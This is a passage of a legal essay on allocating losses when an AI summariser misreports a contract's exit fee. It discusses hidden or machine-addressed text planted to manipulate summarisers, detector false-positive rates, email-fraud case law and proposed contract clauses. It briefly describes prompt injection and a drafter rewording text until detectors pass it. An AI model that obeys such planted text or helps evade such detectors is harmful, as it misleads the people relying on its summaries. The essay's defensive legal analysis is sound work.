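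In version D, the supplier could add a few words to the exit clause saying that the adjustment in Schedule 3 still applies. The supplier may not realise that the term "Charges" is misleading, but it could find out by running the contract through some popular summarisers. The owner could avoid the same loss by asking for a list of every payment due on leaving. Which of them could avoid the loss more easily depends on the case.

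In version A the contract is already clear, so the supplier can do little more. The toolmaker can make the summariser more accurate for everyone, while the owner can check one contract, and it's hard to say which costs less. But the owner and the toolmaker already deal with each other, so if the law leaves the loss with the owner and the toolmaker could prevent it for less, the owner can pay extra for a tool with a guarantee. A small firm has no power to negotiate a guarantee, so this works only if some toolmaker chooses to offer one.

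Calabresi and Melamed consider the distribution of wealth and other reasons of justice as well as efficiency. On those grounds, a court could refuse to let a deceiver keep the fee even if the victim could have prevented the deception for a few dollars.

They also distinguish two ways of protecting a right. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they can take it and pay a price the state sets. An honest supplier buys the customer's freedom to leave, perhaps with a lower monthly price. A supplier that conceals the exit fee takes that freedom without asking. Letting the customer undo the contract protects the freedom better than damages, which would let the supplier take it first and pay later.

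### Learned Hand's formula

A well-known test for carelessness comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944, workers from a tug adjusted mooring lines in New York Harbor, and six barges then broke loose. One, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her. Her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose, so nobody was on board to notice the leak. Nearby tugs could have kept her afloat with their pumps, but she sank with her cargo of flour.

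Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it fails to take a precaution when

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm.

He applied the formula to the barge's owner, which was claiming for its own loss. The owner could recover for all the collision damage, which the attendant could not have prevented, but for only two-thirds of the further damage from the sinking.

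The small firm's owner is also claiming for a loss that some care might have prevented. But the tug's workers were only careless, while a supplier that plants hidden text is deceitful, and courts are much less willing to reduce a careless victim's claim when the other side was deceitful. The barge case is therefore a better guide to the owner's disputes with the toolmaker than with the supplier.

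Hand's formula also needs figures that a court may not have, since nobody knows what share of contracts drafters manipulate. Calabresi and Hirschoff's *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972) instead places the loss on the party best placed to weigh the costs and act, so the court can leave the calculation to that party. This test is simple to apply to hidden text, because the supplier controls the file.

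### How much care a contract deserves

If the owner pays the $48,000 exit fee, the money is a transfer to the supplier and does not make society as a whole poorer. Society loses from bad deals, such as a firm choosing this supplier when a rival would have suited it better, from reduced trust in honest contracts, and from the money both sides spend on attack and defence. Hoffman, in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, expects AI use in disputes over consumer contracts to become "an arms race that just redistributes surplus".

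A rough calculation shows how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a rival's service would have been worth $4,000 more to the firm, and a quarter of misled customers leave early and pay the fee. Suppose also that the summariser omits the fee 5% of the time without any manipulation, close to the 4.5% of clauses that Gemini 3 Flash missed in Yadav and Gurugubelli's tests, and that drafters manipulate one contract in 1,000, always successfully.

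| Cause of the false summary | Expected exit fee per contract | Expected social loss per contract |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | $600 | $200 |
| Manipulation | $12 | $4 |

If the owner can check the exit terms in 15 minutes, at a cost of $15, the check is easily worthwhile, almost entirely because it catches ordinary errors. If manipulation were the only danger, the check would cost more than it saved. All these figures except the error rate are invented, but under these assumptions manipulation would have to affect one contract in 20 to matter as much as ordinary error.

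This supports leaving the version A loss with the owner, at least for a contract this large. A toolmaker that had to cover the fee would expect to pay $600 per contract, while processing one with a general-purpose model costs less than 50 cents. It would probably raise its price sharply or stop answering questions about contracts. For a $10-a-month subscription, the 15 minutes spent checking may be worth more than any mistake would cost, so a customer can sensibly trust the summary and accept an occasional loss.

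### Three rules for dividing the loss

A simple rule could always put the loss on the same party, either the reader or the drafter. A limited rule would put it on the drafter only if the file contained text that was hidden or addressed to machines and that misrepresented or concealed a term.

| Version | Cheapest avoider | Reader always bears it | Drafter always bears it | Limited rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
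| A: summariser's own error | Owner or toolmaker | Owner | Supplier | Owner |
| B: hidden text | Supplier | Owner | Supplier | Supplier |
| C: machine-addressed clause | Supplier | Owner | Supplier | Supplier |
| D: misleading visible terms | Depends on what the supplier knew | Owner | Supplier | Owner, unless ordinary contract law gives relief |

Making the reader bear every loss is cheap to administer, because a court needs only the signed contract. Calabresi and Melamed accept low enforcement costs as one reason for choosing a rule, but point out that this reason alone would always justify letting the stronger side win. If readers bore every loss, drafters would gain from hiding text and lose nothing when someone found it, so more of them would do it. Readers would have to check every contract in full or buy better screening. Honest suppliers would suffer too, because customers who cannot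 recognise a manipulated contract may distrust every supplier.

Zacks (2015) makes the case that the drafter should bear the loss in *The Moral Hazard of Contract Drafting*. He compares the drafter of a standard form to an agent who prepares the contract for both parties while wanting the customer to miss the bad terms. Most reforms try to help the customer or a court spot those terms, but leave the drafter's motive unchanged. Zacks would reverse the usual presumption and require drafters to show with evidence that they disclosed their terms effectively. A supplier might do this by showing that customers, and the summarisers they use, reliably found the exit fee.

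That proposal leaves an honest drafter a defence. Without one, the supplier in version A would have to pay for the mistakes of a summariser that the owner chose. Suppliers would usefully write more plainly and test their contracts on summarisers, but they might also raise prices or forbid customers to use AI. Owners would have less reason to check anything, and toolmakers would have less reason to improve their products, because the supplier would pay for their mistakes.

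If EU lawmakers followed the European Law Institute's *Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making*, a ban on customers' AI tools might not survive, because the report recommends letting consumers challenge terms that prohibit digital assistants. It also says that a consumer whose assistant finds wrong information on its own should seek a remedy from the assistant's provider, which would spare the supplier some version A losses.

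The limited rule is the best of the three. Suppliers would scan their files before sending them, including any that a model drafted. Owners would still check important clauses, because they would bear the losses from ordinary errors. Toolmakers would have a reason to detect hidden text, because finding it could help their customers win a claim.

The rule would apply whether or not anyone at the supplier knew about the text. The supplier can find the text much more easily than the customer can, which supports applying the rule even when a model added the text, though that may seem harsh. The UK competition regulator, the CMA, takes a similar approach to responsibility in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, where the same rules apply whether a business uses AI or human agents. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes that this guidance,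 published in March 2026, is not legally binding.

Under the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a sender who prevents the recipient from storing or printing an electronic record cannot enforce it against the recipient. The parties cannot contract out of this rule. A legislature could treat text that corrupts summaries the same way, regardless of what the sender intended.

The limited rule has two weaknesses. Like any rule that only refuses to enforce a term, it may deter few suppliers unless the law adds a penalty. It would also give drafters a reason to switch to version D. Hoffman predicts a similar shift in consumer contracts generally. Because a customer's AI can easily attack a clear exclusion, he expects firms to make the grounds for refusing a claim vaguer and the procedural conditions stricter. A supplier could replace the $48,000 with "a reasonable adjustment" and require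 written notice within a ten-day window. A summary could include both terms accurately and still leave the owner unable to tell what leaving would cost.

### When someone else altered the file

The supplier and the owner might both be innocent, for example if an intruder in the supplier's email account altered the contract before it reached the owner. The closest cases involve fake payment instructions.

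In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (Sixth Circuit, 2018), one car dealer bought Ford Explorers from another. A hacker got into the seller's email account and sent the buyer false bank details. The buyer wired $736,225 to the hacker and collected the cars. Goldman's *Nigerians Phish a B2B Transaction & Steal $736k. Who Bears the Loss?* quotes the trial judge, who noted that each side said the other was better placed to avoid the loss and found that "both parties were negligent in their business practices". The judge still ruled that the buyer had to pay for the cars. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and sent the case back, and the law firm Troutman reports that the court considered the seller at least partly responsible.

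Courts do not all accept that the party best placed to prevent a fraud should bear the loss. According to the law firm Reminger, an Ohio appeal court said it was "not a foregone conclusion" that Ohio should adopt this rule, but did not have to decide. The law firm BLG (2025) explains that in Canada the payer generally bears the loss unless the contract provides otherwise, the payee was dishonest, or the payee's negligence let the attacker into its email. In a later article on Honeybadger, a cryptocurrency business, BLG adds that courts may be able to split the loss if both sides were careless.

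Splitting the loss would be fair if an intruder altered the supplier's contract and the owner ignored an obvious sign of the change. It would be a poor rule if the supplier planted the text, because the supplier would then be the wrongdoer, as the intruder was, and a split would let it keep part of its gain.

### Whether reliance without screening is unreasonable

Because screening is cheap, a supplier may argue that nobody can reasonably rely on an unscreened summary. The danger is now documented, and Bush and Gray list document-review platforms among the systems that attackers can deceive with prompt injection. A company that reviews thousands of contracts has the knowledge and staff to guard against it.

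For the owner of a small firm, by contrast, the toolmaker decides whether a chatbot screens uploaded files, and it may not tell users either way. The owner's burden is therefore the time needed to find another product and judge whether its screening works. If skipping screening defeated a fraud claim, suppliers could safely target the customers with the weakest tools.

Hoffman expects contract law to become less favourable to people like the owner. He predicts that courts and rule-makers will come to assume everyone has AI help, which would penalise people who do not use it or do not know which tool to trust. The European Law Institute takes the opposite position for consumers, arguing in its report that a trader's duty to provide information should be the same whether or not the customer has a capable assistant. The same reasoning would apply to hidden text, because the supplier's duty not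 to deceive should not weaken when the customer's software gets better.

### When false alarms make screening too expensive

The cost of screening includes dealing with flags as well as running the detector. On the earlier assumptions, manipulation causes an expected social loss of $4 per contract, so screening that catches 90% of it saves $3.60. Suppose running the detector costs five cents, a glance at a flagged sentence costs $1 of someone's time, and a lawyer charges $300 to investigate a flag.

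| False positive rate | Cost per contract if someone glances at each false alarm | Cost per contract if a lawyer investigates each false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44% | $0.05 | $1.37 |
| 4.9% | $0.10 | $14.75 |
| 8.64% | $0.14 | $25.97 |

The rates are the two upper limits calculated earlier for the Claude screening and the result for PIGuard, which would catch less than 90%. Glancing at flagged sentences is worthwhile at all three rates, but sending every flag to a lawyer is worthwhile only at the lowest.

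Whether a legal duty to screen is reasonable depends on what a reader has to do after a flag. If courts treated every unexplained flag as a serious warning, cautious businesses would pay lawyers to clear each one, and screening would cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppliers with long contracts would also face repeated questions about innocent wording. A court that wants readers to screen should expect them only to read the flagged sentence, unless that sentence is alarming.

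### Ignored warnings and failed detectors

An ignored warning may prove that the owner had a reason to look for the exit fee, though not that the owner knew about it. Having a reason to look makes reliance on the summary harder to justify, and how much harder should depend on the warning's content.

Courts have faced a similar question in the payment cases. Bloomberg Law's *Business Email Compromise* describes one in which a buyer received emails with conflicting bank details and paid the wrong account. The buyer argued that questioning the information was not its business. The judge disagreed and said it should have telephoned the seller to confirm. An owner who sees the message "white text on page 7 tells AI models to report free cancellation" has a comparable reason to stop and read the exit terms. A banner saying that AI can make mistakes gives no such reason, because it appears on every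 summary.

The tool's record also matters. If only one flag in 97 is genuine, as it would be at PIGuard's false positive rate under the earlier assumptions, a busy person could reasonably dismiss a vague flag. A court that ignored that record would give readers a reason to buy tools that never flag anything. It would also tempt toolmakers to attach a warning to every file so that they could blame the user later.

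The barge case suggests a sensible compromise when the supplier was careless rather than dishonest. Suppose the owner dismisses a specific warning after signing and pays for another year before reading Schedule 3. The owner could recover for the original mistake, but not for the costs that reading the schedule promptly would have prevented.

The supplier should still be responsible for hidden text that a detector misses, because a failed safeguard does not excuse the deception. The failure matters more in a claim against the toolmaker, if the terms of service allow one.

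The supplier's own scans could help either side. A clean scan before sending the file is some evidence that the supplier was careful about what its drafting model produced. But if the supplier knew about the misleading text and kept rewording it until the detectors passed the file, the scans are evidence of fraud.

### What logs can prove

A toolmaker's logs could record the text extracted from the file, the owner's question, the model's answer and any warning on the screen. These records would be enough to establish whether the summariser received a hidden sentence, but not whether that sentence caused the false answer. Establishing the cause would still require running the summariser repeatedly with and without the sentence. The logs would make those tests more convincing because they record exactly what to repeat.

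They can also damage the owner's case, such as by showing that a follow-up answer stated the fee correctly before the owner signed. An article in the National Law Review warns that even data about when and how often a customer uses a model can reveal strategy, and recommends contracts that forbid the toolmaker from disclosing it. For example, a company bidding for a rival would not want the other side to see every question it asked about the deal.

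Businesses may therefore want detailed logs in one dispute and no logs in the next. The owner can reduce this problem by saving a separate record for each important contract. That record is easier to produce in court than a whole account history, and it does not depend on how long the toolmaker keeps its data.

### Protection for readers who screen

Legislators could encourage screening by protecting readers who do it reasonably. If the owner had used a suitable tool and followed up any specific warning, a court would presume that relying on the summary was justified.

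Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which the Arizona Legislature enacted as *Effect of change or error*, offers a precedent. If two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting changes or errors in electronic records and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of a faulty record if the other would have caught the problem by following the procedure too. The section covers only changes and errors that occur in transmission, such as an order for 100 items that arrives as an order for 1,000, so it would not cover a counterfeit clause that was in the supplier's file from the start.

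Protected status would give readers some certainty. It would also create better evidence, because readers would keep their screening results. It would help most when the supplier's model added the text by accident, since courts are less forgiving of a careless reader when nobody intended to deceive.

However, someone would have to decide which tools qualify. A fixed list would quickly go out of date, and dishonest drafters could test their text against the tools on it. Large toolmakers might lobby for standards that suit their own products. Businesses might run a qualifying tool for the legal protection and ignore the results. The greatest danger is that courts would start to treat readers without protected status as careless, which would hurt the small firms that most need help.

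The presumption's benefits probably outweigh these problems if screening counts in a reader's favour but failing to screen does not count against a reader whom the drafter deceived. The presumption should also apply only if the file contained manipulative text. In version A, the owner's screening would correctly find nothing, which is no reason to release the owner from an honest contract.

### What the parties can write into the contract

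The parties can settle some of this themselves. In an article for Kancelaria Skarbiec, Nogacki proposes a clause in which both sides disclose whether they use AI to analyse documents, agree to treat each other's files as untrusted, and promise not to include content addressed to automated systems. He calls such clauses "rare today" but expects them to become standard.

The available evidence on contracts supports the first part. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that terms about AI were rare. The terms in use tend to cover other risks. Practical Law's *General Contract Clauses* includes a standard promise about whether a supplier's services use AI. Taft's *The Expanding Prevalence of AI Clauses in Contracts* describes promises, made in company acquisitions,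 about the ownership and source of training data. A supplier could keep all of these promises and still hide a command in the contract.

A promise aimed at hidden commands could be short:

> Apart from accessibility text that matches the page and the notes listed in Schedule 4, this file contains no text that a viewer cannot see and no text that tells software how to read or report this agreement. The supplier may not enforce any term that such text misrepresents or conceals.

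The owner could rely on this clause without proving that the supplier meant to deceive anyone. The clause's second sentence matters because ordinary damages would require the owner to prove how much the text had cost the firm. But the owner has to ask for the clause, and a small customer may not have the bargaining power to get it. The clause could also lead a summariser to report wrongly that the file is clean, so screening tools should treat it as an unverified claim.

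Companies could also agree on a checking procedure. For payments, Andrews Myers (2018) recommends a clause that requires each side to confirm new bank details by calling a number they have already verified, and makes whoever skips the call bear any resulting loss. Two companies could similarly agree to compare a contract's displayed and stored text before signing. A supplier that wrote such a clause might use it to blame a small customer for missing text the supplier itself hid, so the clause should not cover text that either side planted.

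Nogacki's more ambitious idea is for both sides to agree on a plain version of the contract's operative text. It would contain the definitions, rights, obligations, caps and deadlines, without flattering descriptions, legal citations or introductory paragraphs. Both sides would give this version to their AI tools but sign the full contract. This would make his test of removing the padding a routine step.

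This would remove much of the wording that might sway a model's judgement, but not the trick in version D, because the narrow definition of "Charges" is operative. Preparing a second text also costs money, and the two texts might conflict, so it makes more sense for a large acquisition than for a small firm's supply contract. The small firm might get more from a one-page table of the price, the length of the contract, the renewal terms and every payment due on leaving, with a clause giving the table priority over the rest of the contract. The supplier would then bear the loss from any error in the table.

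Some text written for machines helps readers, so a complete ban would go too far. The European Law Institute's report recommends that traders give consumers required information in a form that software can process as well as one that people can understand. A contract could include machine-readable notes with its dates and amounts, as long as the notes are visible, match the main text and appear on a list in the contract. The notes should state facts without instructing the customer's software what to do with them.

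Secretly marking a document to detect AI use is a bad idea, even when the motive is harmless. The organisers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, acknowledged that they had secretly marked every submission to detect reviewers who used AI. Nogacki advises parties to a contract not to copy this, because a hidden test looks the same as a hidden attack to anyone who finds it. A supplier can instead ask its customer whether it uses a summariser.

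Better standard wording may come from the European Law Institute's *Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, a project with the UN's trade law commission that runs until March 2027. The terms will cover contracts between businesses as well as consumer contracts. The institute's interim report already identified prompt injection as a way to manipulate a consumer's assistant and suggested design rules to reduce the risk. Those rules would bind the companies that build assistants, so the model terms would still need to include a promise from the contract's drafter.
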